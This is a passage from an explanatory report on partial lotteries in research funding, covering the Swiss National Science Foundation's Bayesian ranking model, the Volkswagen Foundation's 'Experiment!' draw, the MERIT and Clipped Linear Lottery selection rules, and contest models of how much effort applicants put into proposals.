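The SNSF first tried drawing lots in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends junior researchers abroad for up to two years. The trial ran from 2018 to 2020, and the first draws took place in 2019. Two panel members scored each application from 1 to 6, and the panel met to discuss those that were neither clearly excellent nor clearly poor. If the panel still couldn't choose between the last few applications around the funding line, it could draw lots.

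*The experimental research funder's handbook* describes how staff wrote each application's number on a piece of paper and sealed it in an opaque capsule, and a panel member then drew capsules from a transparent bowl on camera. SNSF told applicants when a draw had decided their case, and told the losers that it would have funded them if it had had more money. No applicant objected to the draw, and the number of applications didn't rise. Some panel members worried that using a draw would harm SNSF's reputation or make reviewers less rigorous, but acceptance grew with experience.

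Only 12 of the 296 applications in the two 2019 calls entered a draw. The handbook's count of eight winners, four from each call, is probably wrong, because only four applications entered the February draw and all of them would have won. For the August call, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) reports eight entrants and four winners.

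The panels found it hard to decide which applications should enter the draw. They looked for a gap in the average scores near the funding line, but often there wasn't one. The SNSF developed its statistical model to make this decision consistent. The SNSF allowed draws in all its schemes from March 2021 and introduced the model in 2022.

### From votes to a random zone

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the model. Several of them worked for SNSF, and one, Matthias Egger, was president of its Research Council. They treat each vote as a sum of four parts:

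vote = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the assessor + noise.

Leniency is negative for a strict assessor, and it can vary somewhat between proposals around the assessor's typical level. The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats the proposals' qualities as samples from one shared distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the votes. It therefore shrinks each quality estimate towards the average, especially when the votes are few or inconsistent. The model is also Bayesian, so it gives each proposal a range of plausible qualities, with probabilities, instead of a single number.

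The rest of the method turns those ranges into decisions:

1. A computer generates thousands of sets of plausible qualities, given the votes, and ranks the proposals within each set.
2. Each proposal's expected rank is its average rank across the sets. This equals one plus the sum, over all the other proposals, of the probability that the other proposal is better.
3. Each proposal also gets a 50% credible interval, which covers the middle half of its ranks.
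4. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget can cover.
5. SNSF funds a proposal if its whole interval is better than the line and rejects it if its whole interval is worse. Proposals whose intervals cross the line go into the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

A proposal therefore enters the draw if the model gives it somewhere between a 25% and a 75% chance of ranking above the line.

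### Five proposals and two grants

Suppose five assessors mark five proposals, and the funder can afford two grants. The fifth assessor is strict and has a conflict of interest on proposal C.

| Proposal | First four marks | Strict assessor | Raw average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 3 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| C | 5, 4, 5, 4 | none | 4.5 | 4.5 |
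| D | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| E | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

C has a higher raw average than B and wins the second grant, but only because the strict assessor didn't mark C. On the other four proposals, this assessor's marks were about 1.2 points below the other assessors' average. Adding 1.2 points to each of this assessor's marks puts B ahead.

The full model estimates leniency, quality and noise together. As a shortcut, take the corrected averages as the best estimates of quality and suppose that each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that B is really better than C is then 59%. Working out every such comparison gives these ranks:

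| Proposal | Expected rank | 50% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 to 1 | Fund |
| B | 2.6 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| C | 2.8 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| D | 3.6 | 3 to 4 | Reject |
| E | 5.0 | 5 to 5 | Reject |

The budget covers two proposals, so the funding line is at B's expected rank of 2.6. The intervals for B and C both include that line, so a draw between them decides the second grant.

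The draw lowers the chance of funding the best of the middle three proposals. B has a 54% chance of being the best, C has 37% and D has 9%, so giving B the grant would be right more often than the draw, which picks the best 46% of the time. This is an example of what Goldberg, Fanti and Shah proved, that a funder who trusts its probability model has no need to randomize.

Overlapping intervals show only that the votes can't reliably separate the proposals, and one of them may well be better. SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* nonetheless describes the proposals in a draw as "of exactly the same scientific quality".

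### What happened with real votes

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to votes from the February 2020 fellowship call to see what it would have recommended. The panels had funded or rejected 102 of the 181 applications without discussion, so the model ranked the 79 in the middle.

| Panel | Discussed | Funded outright | In the draw | Grants to draw for | Rejected outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
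| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Medicine | 14 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Science and engineering | 18 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 28 | 8 | 4 | 43 |

Three of the five panels needed no draw. Overall, eight applications would have entered one, or 10% of those discussed and about 4% of those submitted.

The second case was SNSF's largest scheme, Project Funding, which supports established researchers. Four panels had voted on 353 proposals in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, and the model combined the results into one ranking. With enough money for 30% of the proposals, the provisional funding line fell at the 106th. A cluster of proposals had intervals that crossed the line. Heyard and colleagues plotted them but did not say how many there were.

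Nobody knows the true order of real proposals, so Heyard and colleagues tested the model's rankings by simulating 500 panels of ten assessors, each marking 50 proposals with known true ranks. Ranking by raw average had a mean squared error of 4.3, or a typical error of about 2.1 places. The simplest version of the model, without any draw, had a mean squared error of 3.7, or about 1.9 places.

### Does the data really set the width?

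SNSF's method widens the random zone when the votes near the funding line are inconsistent, and narrows or empties it when they are consistent. The zone can therefore differ between panels and between calls without anyone resetting it. A single fixed threshold would give every proposal that passes the same chance, however clearly the reviewers preferred some of them.

The width depends on the choice of interval as well as on the votes. Heyard and colleagues call 50% a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. In the example above, a 90% interval for D would run from rank 2 to rank 4 and cross the funding line. D would then have a one-in-three chance of the second grant, although its chance of being the best of the three is only 9% under the model. With normally distributed uncertainty, a 95% interval is almost three times as wide as a 50% interval.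 So the votes can establish that one panel's zone should be twice as wide as another's, but the actual widths depend on which interval is chosen.

The model also can't detect errors that the whole panel shares, because it estimates uncertainty from how much the panel's members disagree. In the Project Funding case, they disagreed very little. The reliability of a single member's vote was 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.34 for a single reviewer at NIH. SNSF's panel members vote after hearing the same referees present the proposal and discussing it together, which probably makes their votes more alike. If the referees have misjudged a proposal, the other members may repeat the mistake, and their agreement will lower the model's estimate of uncertainty.

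Comparisons between separate panels suggest that this matters. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. Their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bieri and colleagues cite four studies in which two independent panels made the same funding decision in 65% to 83% of cases, so a different panel would have changed at least 17% of the decisions. SNSF has typically drawn lots for under 5% of applications, so much of the luck in its decisions probably still comes from who sits on the panel.

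The number of applications in the draw also depends on how much review they get. For the August 2019 fellowship call, Bieri and colleagues simulated a cheaper procedure with no panel meeting, in which applications whose average scores tied at the funding line entered a draw. Of the 134 applications, 19 would have entered the draw with three reviewers per application and 23 with two, compared with the eight that actually did. The cheaper procedure agreed with the official decisions for 81% of applications with three reviewers and 87% with two, which is about as often as two full panels agree. Using it for both 2019 calls would have saved about $91,000 and 31 hours of meetings.

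### How often has SNSF drawn lots?

Draws have remained rare. In March 2021, SNSF used them to rank nine of 278 proposals (3.2%), according to *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021), a *Nature* news story. SNSF used draws only to break ties, so the story is almost certainly mistaken in also reporting that lots decided all 82 fellowships awarded from one pool of 166 applications.

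*An almost fair system under stress*, an undated article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports that draws had decided 4.5% of SNSF's project applications up to then. This is the only overall figure, and SNSF doesn't seem to have published the total number of grants won by draw. If that rate still held, about 65 applications in a round of 1,451 would go into a draw, and perhaps half of those would win.

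Project Funding received a record number of applications in October 2025, and the applicants asked for 1.3 billion francs. The comparable figures for 2021 were 944 applications and 774 million francs (SNSF, 2025). The success rate fell from 36% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to SNSF's *Annual report 2025*, and federal cuts will reduce SNSF's budget by about 200 million francs between 2027 and 2029.

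The SNSF has responded by limiting how many proposals each researcher can submit and how much money each proposal can request. It has not widened the draw, and a lower success rate doesn't do so automatically. The number of proposals in the draw depends on how many lie close to the funding line, and if quality is normally distributed, proposals are closest together in quality near the middle of the ranking. Moving the line from the top 36% to the top 30% would then shrink the share of proposals in the draw by about 7%, if the votes stayed equally precise. More proposals will enter the draw if total applications grow, but the draw does little to reduce the pressure on reviewers, who still have to assess all the others.

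Under the current rules, panel members vote on a nine-point scale, and the model ranks the proposals. A separate committee then sets the funding line. If the line falls within a group of proposals that the ranking can't separate, the committee may draw lots or fund none of them. SNSF's factsheet for panel members describes the draw as the normal step when the money won't cover the whole group. Because the committee can reject the whole group instead of drawing lots, human judgement still affects the proposals that the draw was supposed to protect from it.

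### Did the winners do better research?

Nobody has published a comparison of what winners and losers of the Swiss draw went on to achieve. Egger promised in 2021 that SNSF would track both groups. The handbook describes a plan to compare their careers as part of a larger study of fellowship applicants, but warns that too few proposals had entered the draw to support any conclusions. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (August 2026) that it was still unclear from trials of funding lotteries how they affect long-term project quality.

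Switzerland could produce better evidence than New Zealand. The earlier estimate for the Explorer scheme was that detecting a 10% rise in publications would require 2,600 researchers. If about 65 project applications entered the draw in each of two rounds a year, or 130 a year, SNSF would reach that number in about twenty years. The effect might be easier to detect in Switzerland because the grants are much larger. In October 2025, applicants asked for an average of about 900,000 francs each.

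SNSF could also run the test described earlier for the Explorer scheme, by checking whether the better-ranked winners of the draw produced better research. It wouldn't need an extra ranking, because it already has a full set of panel votes on every proposal in the draw.

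## What happened when a German foundation drew projects by lot?

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, let a jury choose some projects and drew about as many by lot from the same pool. A similar share of projects in each group led to publications, but the groups were too small to show whether the jury chose better than chance. This is still more direct evidence than there is from New Zealand or Switzerland, where neither country's funder has published a comparison between reviewers' favourites and projects drawn by lot.

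### Seventeen picks and seventeen draws

The Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme ran from 2013 to 2021. It paid up to €120,000 for up to 18 months of work on daring ideas in the natural sciences, engineering and life sciences, and it accepted failure as a possible outcome. Applicants sent a three-page outline without their names, as applicants do in New Zealand. A jury chose every winner in the first four rounds. Yearly figures in Röbbecke and Simon (2023), *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, add up to 67 winners among 2,303 applications (3%) for those rounds.

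In *Give Chance a Chance*, Walsweer explains why the Foundation added a draw in 2017. A jury of about ten people couldn't cover every field, so some niche subjects had no advocate. Some proposals also divided the jury so sharply that it couldn't decide. The worry about niche subjects is close to the protection claim. A jury that consistently undervalues certain kinds of idea makes a systematic error, and adding up its votes more carefully won't remove it.

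From 2017, each round had four steps:

1. Staff checked the applications against the scheme's criteria and made a shortlist.
2. Two jury members with suitable expertise assessed each shortlisted proposal.
3. The jury met, removed the proposals it considered unfit for funding and picked the best 15 to 20. Each member had one wild card, which could push a proposal through against the other votes.
4. The Foundation put every eligible proposal into a lottery drum and drew as many as the jury had picked, while its legal adviser watched.

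The first of these rounds went as follows, according to Walsweer.

| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 594 |
| On the staff's shortlist | 119 |
| Removed by the jury | 34 |
| In the drum | 85 |
| Picked by the jury (one by wild card) | 17 |
| Drawn from the drum | 17 |
| Both picked and drawn | 5 |
| Funded | 29 |

Removing 34 proposals from the shortlist of 119 left 85 in the drum, including the projects that the jury had already chosen. Five of the numbers drawn belonged to those projects. A random draw would produce 3.4 such duplicates on average, and five or more about 22% of the time. Each of the 68 eligible proposals that the jury had passed over had a one-in-five chance of a grant.

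The German draw was much wider than the Swiss one, which includes only proposals close to the funding line. It included 71% of the shortlist, from the jury's favourites to proposals the jury considered merely acceptable. But staff decided most cases, rejecting 80% of the applications before the jury saw any.

### What did the winners think?

The Foundation commissioned Martina Röbbecke and Dagmar Simon, of the consultancy Evaconsult, to study the scheme from 2018. With the Austrian institute Joanneum Research, they surveyed the 165 people funded from 2013 to 2019, and 123 (75%) replied. They also interviewed 37 winners from the rounds with a draw, 14 of them twice. They thought surveying rejected applicants would also have been useful, but they lacked the resources.

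Most of the grant winners surveyed saw advantages in drawing lots. Röbbecke and Simon report that 88% said it avoids conflicts of interest and unconscious bias, 85% that it gives people equal chances, and 74% that it gives risky research better chances. But 70% also saw a danger that it would select weaker projects. The question was about lotteries in general, and interviewees were more comfortable with a draw that came after checks by staff and a jury. About 40% of those surveyed had won their grants before the scheme used a draw.

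*Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* (Knoke), the Foundation's summary of the final report, gives somewhat higher approval, 92% for equal chances and 80% for better chances for risky research. *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel, 2023) attributes the same figures to a survey of only 25 winners, so the larger survey is the better guide.

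Eva Barlösius and Axel Philipps surveyed researchers outside the scheme. They wrote to more than 2,150 people with doctorates at universities in Lower Saxony, and 224 completed the questionnaire, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Workshop „Riskante Forschung durch Losverfahren“ am 8. Juni 2021* (2021). About 68% rejected a draw among all formally correct applications, but 62% accepted one after a committee had reviewed them, and 88% accepted one between applications of equal quality. Support fell when the decision involved a lot of money or prestige. These figures are rough because only about 10% of those contacted replied, but respondents' conditions for accepting a draw resemble those that applicants set in New Zealand.

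At the same workshop, Martin Reinhart and Cornelia Schendzielorz argued that nobody has shown peer review to be strongly biased in general, and that lotteries weaken the organised scepticism by which scientists test each other's work. Other participants replied that "Experiment!" still used peer review. That is true of the 119 shortlisted proposals, but the other 475 never reached a jury.

### More women, more postdocs, more risk?

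Women won one in six awards before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which Knoke reports was in line with their share of applications. The share of winners who were postdocs on fixed-term contracts more than doubled from the 2013–2016 rounds to the 2017 and 2018 rounds, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's workshop report. The Foundation thinks the two changes are linked, because early-career researchers benefit more from a draw and more of them are women.

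The evidence for the increase among women is fairly weak. Women received about 11 of the 67 awards before the change and about 29 of the 117 after it. Even if their underlying chances had stayed the same, a difference in shares at least this large would occur nearly one time in five.

The draw probably doesn't explain all of the increase either. If women had still won only one in six of the jury's awards, they would have needed about one in three of those drawn by lot to reach a quarter overall, which is more than their share of applications. More women applied in the later rounds, which may explain some of the rise. The jury never saw names in either period, so bias against women's names can't explain the earlier figure, but the jury might have preferred topics or writing styles more common among established researchers. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) reports a 23% increase in funded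 projects from women at another German funder, which drew lots first and reviewed afterwards.

Whether the draw led to riskier research is even harder to tell. More than 80% of the winners surveyed said that trying out new methods was a relevant description of their project, but only 28% said that challenging accepted knowledge, one of the scheme's main aims, fully applied to it. The winners were describing their own work, and the figures combine those chosen by the jury with those chosen by lot. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's workshop report, very few projects had proved unworkable by the time of the survey. The projects may have been less risky than the scheme intended, or the winners may have changed course when an idea failed. Some winners said they protected themselves by publishing partial or negative results.

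### Did the jury choose better than the drum?

The Foundation included the jury's picks in the drum, so the 17 drawn proposals were a random sample of all 85. Comparing them with the jury's 17 therefore shows how the jury did against pure chance. If the drum had held only the proposals the jury passed over, the expected gap between the groups would have been a quarter larger. According to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020), the Foundation also didn't tell winners how it had chosen them, so none could gain confidence from knowing that a jury had backed them.

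Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, told Knoke that 60% of each group produced publications, and that the groups didn't differ in their numbers of articles or patent applications. Bischler concluded that the Foundation had increased diversity without lowering quality. DORA, an organisation that promotes better ways of assessing research, published an account of a talk by Bischler in 2025. The account, *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, adds that the groups' later funding and careers were also very similar.

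The sample is too small to support a conclusion that strong. The four rounds with a draw made 117 awards, so each group had fewer than 60 projects even if the data covered every award. With 60% publishing in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 18 percentage points in either direction.

A rough calculation shows how large a difference to expect. If scores are normally distributed, the top fifth of a pool averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean score. If the correlation between scores and output is r, the output of those projects should average 1.4 × r standard deviations above the mean. For an outcome that 60% of projects achieve, one standard deviation is 49 percentage points.

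| If the jury predicted output as well as | Correlation | Expected gap | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH reviewers, among top-scoring grants | 0.09 | 6 points | about 1,000 |
| Austrian Science Fund reviewers, among funded grants | 0.26 | 18 points | about 120 |

The Austrian correlation comes from earlier work by Mutz and others, and the last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A jury as good as NIH's reviewers would therefore have looked no better than the lottery in a scheme of this size. At 17 projects a round, the Foundation would need almost 60 rounds to detect such a jury's advantage. The result makes it unlikely that the jury was far better than the Austrian reviewers. The protection claim would require the jury's favourites to be worse than average. The result gives no sign of this, though a modest disadvantage would have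 been just as hard to detect.

Publication is also a crude measure of success for a scheme meant to produce breakthroughs. In the Volkswagen Foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*, Röbbecke warns that publications often appear too late to be counted and that risky projects can help later work without producing papers. The evaluators therefore relied mainly on what winners said about their own results.

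### A stronger evaluation

Mutz and colleagues propose a doubly randomized preference trial that follows funded and unfunded applicants at four points in time. In this kind of trial, researchers usually first assign people at random to one of two arms. Chance decides who gets the treatment in one arm, and people choose for themselves in the other. Comparing the arms shows whether the way of choosing affects the results. In the version for "Experiment!", the treatment is a grant, and the jury's decision replaces people's own choice.

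In the first round, chance alone decided which 12 of the 68 proposals the jury had passed over were funded, so comparing them with the other 56 would measure how a grant affects projects the jury didn't favour. The jury's 17 picks have no such control group, because the Foundation funded them all. If they did better than the 56, the reason could be the jury's skill, the money or both. Mutz and colleagues suggest matching funded applicants with similar unfunded ones, but this can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

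They point out several other obstacles. Thirty to forty grants a year, spread over very different fields, are probably too few for reliable statistics. The Foundation never set out how the scheme was supposed to achieve its aims, so evaluators have no agreed measure of success. The jury gave no continuous scores, so evaluators can't compare proposals just above and just below a cutoff. Nobody knows how reliably staff made the shortlist. And the Foundation doubled the number of awards in the same year that it introduced the draw, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

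Mutz and colleagues recommend that funders plan the evaluation before the first draw, define how they will measure boldness, and ask all applicants to agree in advance to share data on their later output. If the jury had also scored each proposal in the draw, researchers could have run the test suggested earlier for New Zealand's Explorer scheme. Range restriction would have been less of a problem than in the NIH studies, because the lottery winners came from the whole eligible pool.

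### After "Experiment!"

In the 2025 talk, Bischler said that some jury members had doubts at first but all came to favour the procedure, and that no applicant complained. DORA also reports that the draw was seen as a way to save reviewers time when they can't distinguish between many good proposals. "Experiment!" probably didn't save much time, because the jury still had to pick its favourites and, as Röbbecke and Simon note, from 2017 also had to decide which other proposals were good enough to enter the draw.

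The Foundation has since tested distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, as another answer to the shortage of reviewers. Stafford, Butters and colleagues, in *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, describe a trial in the 2024 round of "Open Up", a scheme for the humanities and social sciences. A panel and the applicants separately assessed 140 proposals, and the Foundation agreed to fund both sets of choices. The panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10, with three on both lists.

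Two random lists of that length would share 0.8 proposals on average, and would share three or more only about 3% of the time. The panel and the applicants therefore seem to have agreed somewhat about quality, but most of the winners depended on who reviewed them. Stafford and colleagues consider the method acceptable, efficient and robust, but warn that it may favour different proposals than a panel would. The Foundation funded both lists, so it can later compare their results. However, 18 grants will be even weaker evidence of which reviewers chose better than the 117 "Experiment!" grants were of whether the jury or the lottery did.

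## How should the chance of winning depend on the score?

Most partial lotteries give every proposal in the pool the same chance, so a small difference in score still matters a lot at the edge of the pool. A funder can reduce this effect by letting the chance rise gradually with the score, but this also gives applicants more reason to polish their proposals. The best design depends on why the funder wants a draw.

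### What happens at the edge of the pool?

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. The top proposal wins outright, and the next two enter a lottery for the other award, each with a one-half chance. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's mark by a point, it joins that lottery, and all three proposals then have a one-third chance. The panel therefore still has a reason to argue about the ranking, but over fourth place instead of second.

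The jump can be much larger under a rule like the Swiss one, which draws among proposals whose uncertainty intervals cross the funding line. Suppose ten proposals compete for three awards, and the line sits at the third proposal's estimated quality. If only the top three have intervals that reach the line, all three win. If the third proposal's estimate falls very slightly, the line falls with it and may touch the intervals of the other seven, so that all ten enter a draw with a 30% chance each. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* calls this switch from no randomness to a draw among all the proposals maximum instability.

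Goldberg, Fanti and Shah tested how unstable real lotteries might be, using reviews of 353 Swiss grant proposals and of several thousand papers accepted by two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. They simulated awarding grants or conference talks to the top 10%, then searched for the one-point change to a single review that would change the result most. Under the Swiss rule, it shifted a paper's chance of selection by 0.53 at ICLR and 0.63 at NeurIPS, and a grant proposal's by 0.92.

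These are the worst cases among thousands of possible changes, and most would have far less effect. The figure of 0.92 also doesn't apply to the Swiss National Science Foundation's own draws, because the simulation built its intervals by leaving out one reviewer at a time, while the Foundation uses a statistical model.

Because reviews are noisy, a proposal's chance of winning before it is reviewed rises gradually with its true quality, even under a strict cutoff. Smoothing the rule therefore changes applicants' prospects less than the size of these jumps suggests. Smoothing matters more once the scores are in, when applicants can see how one reviewer's mark affected their chances. It also limits how much a reviewer can help a friend by adding a point.

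### MERIT: preparing for the worst ranking

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah have proposed two remedies. The earlier one, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), addresses how to choose when the funder can't put probabilities on the reviewers' errors, which is a different problem from instability.

The funder gives each proposal a range of possible quality, such as the span from its lowest mark to its highest. If two ranges overlap, the funder treats the order of those proposals as unknown. If one range lies wholly above another, the proposal with the higher range counts as better. Many complete rankings may fit these facts. For k awards, MERIT chooses the proposals' chances to

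maximize the minimum, over all possible rankings, of the sum of the chances given to the true top k.

The chances must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. MERIT sets them to maximize the expected number of top proposals that the funder picks under the least favourable ranking.

Suppose there are four proposals and two awards. Proposal 1 is clearly better than 3 and 4, but proposal 2 can't be clearly ranked against any of the others. Proposal 1 must be in the top two, and any of the others could join it. A funder who picks 1 and 2 is sure of only one correct choice, because 3 or 4 might be second. Funding proposal 1 and drawing one of the other three at random gives an expected 1⅓ correct choices, whichever ranking is true. This extends the earlier coin toss between two proposals that a funder can't compare.

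MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. A draw among all proposals above a threshold can do this, because it ignores clear differences between them.

Listing every possible top group would take far too long with thousands of proposals, so the program starts with a few. It then finds the rankings under which its current plan does worst and revises the plan, repeating this until no ranking can make the plan do worse. This took under five minutes on an ordinary laptop for more than 11,000 conference submissions.

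MERIT differs little from the Swiss rule when reviewers largely agree. With the Foundation's own statistical intervals, the Swiss rule would have funded about 99 of the 353 proposals outright and drawn seven more at random from 13. MERIT would have funded 100 and drawn six from 12. The rules differ more on the NeurIPS data. With one set of intervals, the Swiss rule gave every paper in the draw a 20% chance, while MERIT's chances ranged from 16% to 83%. In the worst case, MERIT picked up to 19 percentage points more of the top group than the Swiss rule. MERIT is designed to do well on that measure, so the result shows how much protection a cautious funder could gain, but it doesn't show that MERIT would fund better research on average.

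MERIT uses only whether two ranges overlap, not how much they overlap. A small change in a mark can create or remove an overlap, so MERIT can be unstable too, although Goldberg, Fanti and Shah proved that it avoids the most extreme jump. With 10% of candidates selected, the largest effects of a one-point change were as follows.

| Reviews | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR papers | 0.53 | 0.31 |
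| NeurIPS papers | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Swiss grant proposals | 0.92 | 0.47 |

With a third of the NeurIPS papers selected, one point could move a paper's chance under MERIT by 0.85.

Under both rules, a larger budget can also lower an applicant's chance of winning. With one award in the four-proposal example, proposals 1 and 2 would each have a 50% chance. A second award makes proposal 1 certain to win but cuts proposal 2's chance to one third, because proposals 3 and 4 now enter the draw. In the Swiss data, funding 90 proposals instead of 89 lowered some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule from 75% to 52%.

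### A chance that rises in a straight line

The later remedy, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance of winning rise in a straight line with the score. Proposals below a floor have no chance, and those above a ceiling are certain to win. The rule is

chance = slope × score + shift,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. The funder chooses the slope. The shift is the same for every proposal, and the program sets it so that the chances add up to the number of awards.

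Goldberg, Fanti and Shah illustrate the rule with four candidates and two places. They use a slope of 2 and a shift of −0.6, which gives chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, these scores would produce that result:

| Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

If the second candidate's score rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the chances would add up to 2.1 if the shift stayed the same, so the shift must fall to −0.65. The second candidate's chance becomes 0.25 and the third's becomes 0.75. There is no cutoff score at which a candidate's chance suddenly jumps. A larger budget also never lowers anyone's chance, because it can only raise the shift.

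The formal requirement is that

total change in all chances ≤ L × total change in all review scores,

where a smaller L means a more stable rule. If the funder scores each candidate by the average of r reviews, a slope of L × r/2 satisfies it. The division by 2 is needed because whatever one candidate gains, the others must lose.

### How much quality does stability cost?

Stability requires a wide pool. One point on one of r reviews moves the average by 1/r points. If the funder wants such a change to move a proposal's own chance by no more than m, the distance between the floor and the ceiling must be about

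1/(r × m) points.

With three reviewers and a limit of 0.1, that is 3.3 points. This is a large part of a ten-point scale, and because conference scores bunch closely, it would put a large share of papers into the draw. With ten reviewers, one point is enough. A funder with few reviewers therefore has to choose between giving one reviewer a lot of influence and drawing lots among proposals with quite different scores.

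Goldberg, Fanti and Shah also proved a limit on the loss compared with always taking the top scores. In terms of the distance between floor and ceiling, the average score of the winners falls by at most

¼ × distance × share of applicants rejected.

For a distance of 3.3 points and a 10% success rate, the limit is 0.75 points. A different rule with the same stability guarantee could lower this limit by at most 10%.

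This loss is in review scores, and the expected loss in research quality is smaller. If scores have a reliability of 0.6 and equal, normally distributed noise, an average score 0.75 points lower means an expected quality 0.45 points lower.

Softmax selection also makes the chance of winning rise gradually with the score. It gives each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with the score, draws one with probability proportional to its weight, and repeats until all the places are full. Soft best-of-n uses the same kind of weighting. Softmax can meet the same stability requirement, but it gives every candidate some chance, so many weak candidates can together have most of the probability.

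Suppose one candidate scores 1, another 999 score 0, and there is one place. A softmax lottery that weights each candidate by e<sup>score/0.2</sup> picks the top candidate about 13% of the time. A Clipped Linear Lottery with the same stability guarantee picks that candidate every time, because the others fall below the score needed to have any chance. In tests on Swiss and conference reviews, the Clipped Linear Lottery lost less average score than softmax at every level of stability tried, though the gap narrowed when more candidates could win.

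A funder can't always have both stability and MERIT's rule against passing over a clearly better proposal. If scores were so precise that no two proposals' ranges overlapped, the rule would require a strict ranking, and a tiny change in scores at the funding line could swap a winner with a loser. The funder can avoid this conflict by treating one proposal as clearly better than another only when the gap between their scores is larger than the distance between floor and ceiling.

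Nobody has yet shown how reviewers would respond to a smooth lottery. A panel might stop arguing over borderline cases because one point would change a proposal's chance of winning only slightly. Or it might argue about more proposals, because a point would affect the chances of all of them.

### Why a draw could save applicants' time

The discussion so far treats proposals as fixed, but applicants decide how much work to put into them. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models a funding round as a contest. Each scientist has a project of a certain value and chooses how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, though better ideas are easier to write up. The funder wants to maximize the value of the research it funds minus the value of the research that scientists give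 up to write proposals.

If reviewers judged perfectly, applicants would keep improving their proposals until the scientist with the best excluded project could gain nothing by matching them. The weakest winner would then spend almost as much on the proposal as the grant was worth. In a lottery, scientists compete for a ticket instead of a grant. If one ticket in three wins, a ticket is worth a third as much as the grant, so people will put a third as much effort into getting one.

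The table shows the model's results for a funder that can support 15% of researchers, assuming perfect reviewers and Gross and Bergstrom's baseline values. Projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, with most near 0.25, and scientists recover a third of their effort because writing sharpens their ideas. In the last column, each winner also gets a career benefit worth 0.25, such as a promotion, that adds no scientific value.

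| Rule | Value per grant | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain with career benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Draw from the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Draw from everyone, with no proposals | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The draw from the best 45% funds projects worth 18% less on average, but science gains more overall. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per grant depends on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, not on how many win. A draw therefore helps most when money is scarce and many projects deserve funding.

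The last row shows a limit of the model, which favours abolishing proposals altogether because it assumes a fixed group of researchers in which even the worst project is worth a quarter as much as the best. A real funder that gave money to anyone who asked would soon receive worse ideas. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that a draw might change who applies.

Noisy reviewing also makes ordinary competitions less wasteful than they appear in the table, since polishing a proposal improves its chances less when reviewers can't tell good proposals apart. The model assumes that panels don't systematically prefer weaker proposals, so its case for a draw is unrelated to the protection claim.

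Some evidence supports the idea that applicants' effort depends on what they stand to win. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. But that was an ordinary competition. In New Zealand, most applicants surveyed said the Explorer draw hadn't changed how long they spent. This is only weak evidence against the model, because applicants still had to persuade the assessors before they could enter the draw.

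The contest model also suggests a drawback of smooth lotteries. Gross and Bergstrom examined draws with several tiers, in which proposals in a higher tier have a better chance. Both the value of the funded projects and the waste were between their levels in a competition and in a flat draw. A chance that rises steadily with the score would probably have a similar effect, since every improvement would help an applicant a little, whereas in a flat draw more polishing doesn't help once a proposal is safely over the threshold.

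### Who applied when the British Academy introduced a draw?

The best evidence on whether a draw attracts more applicants comes from the British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022 it has awarded its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, by a draw in which every application that passes a quality threshold has the same chance.

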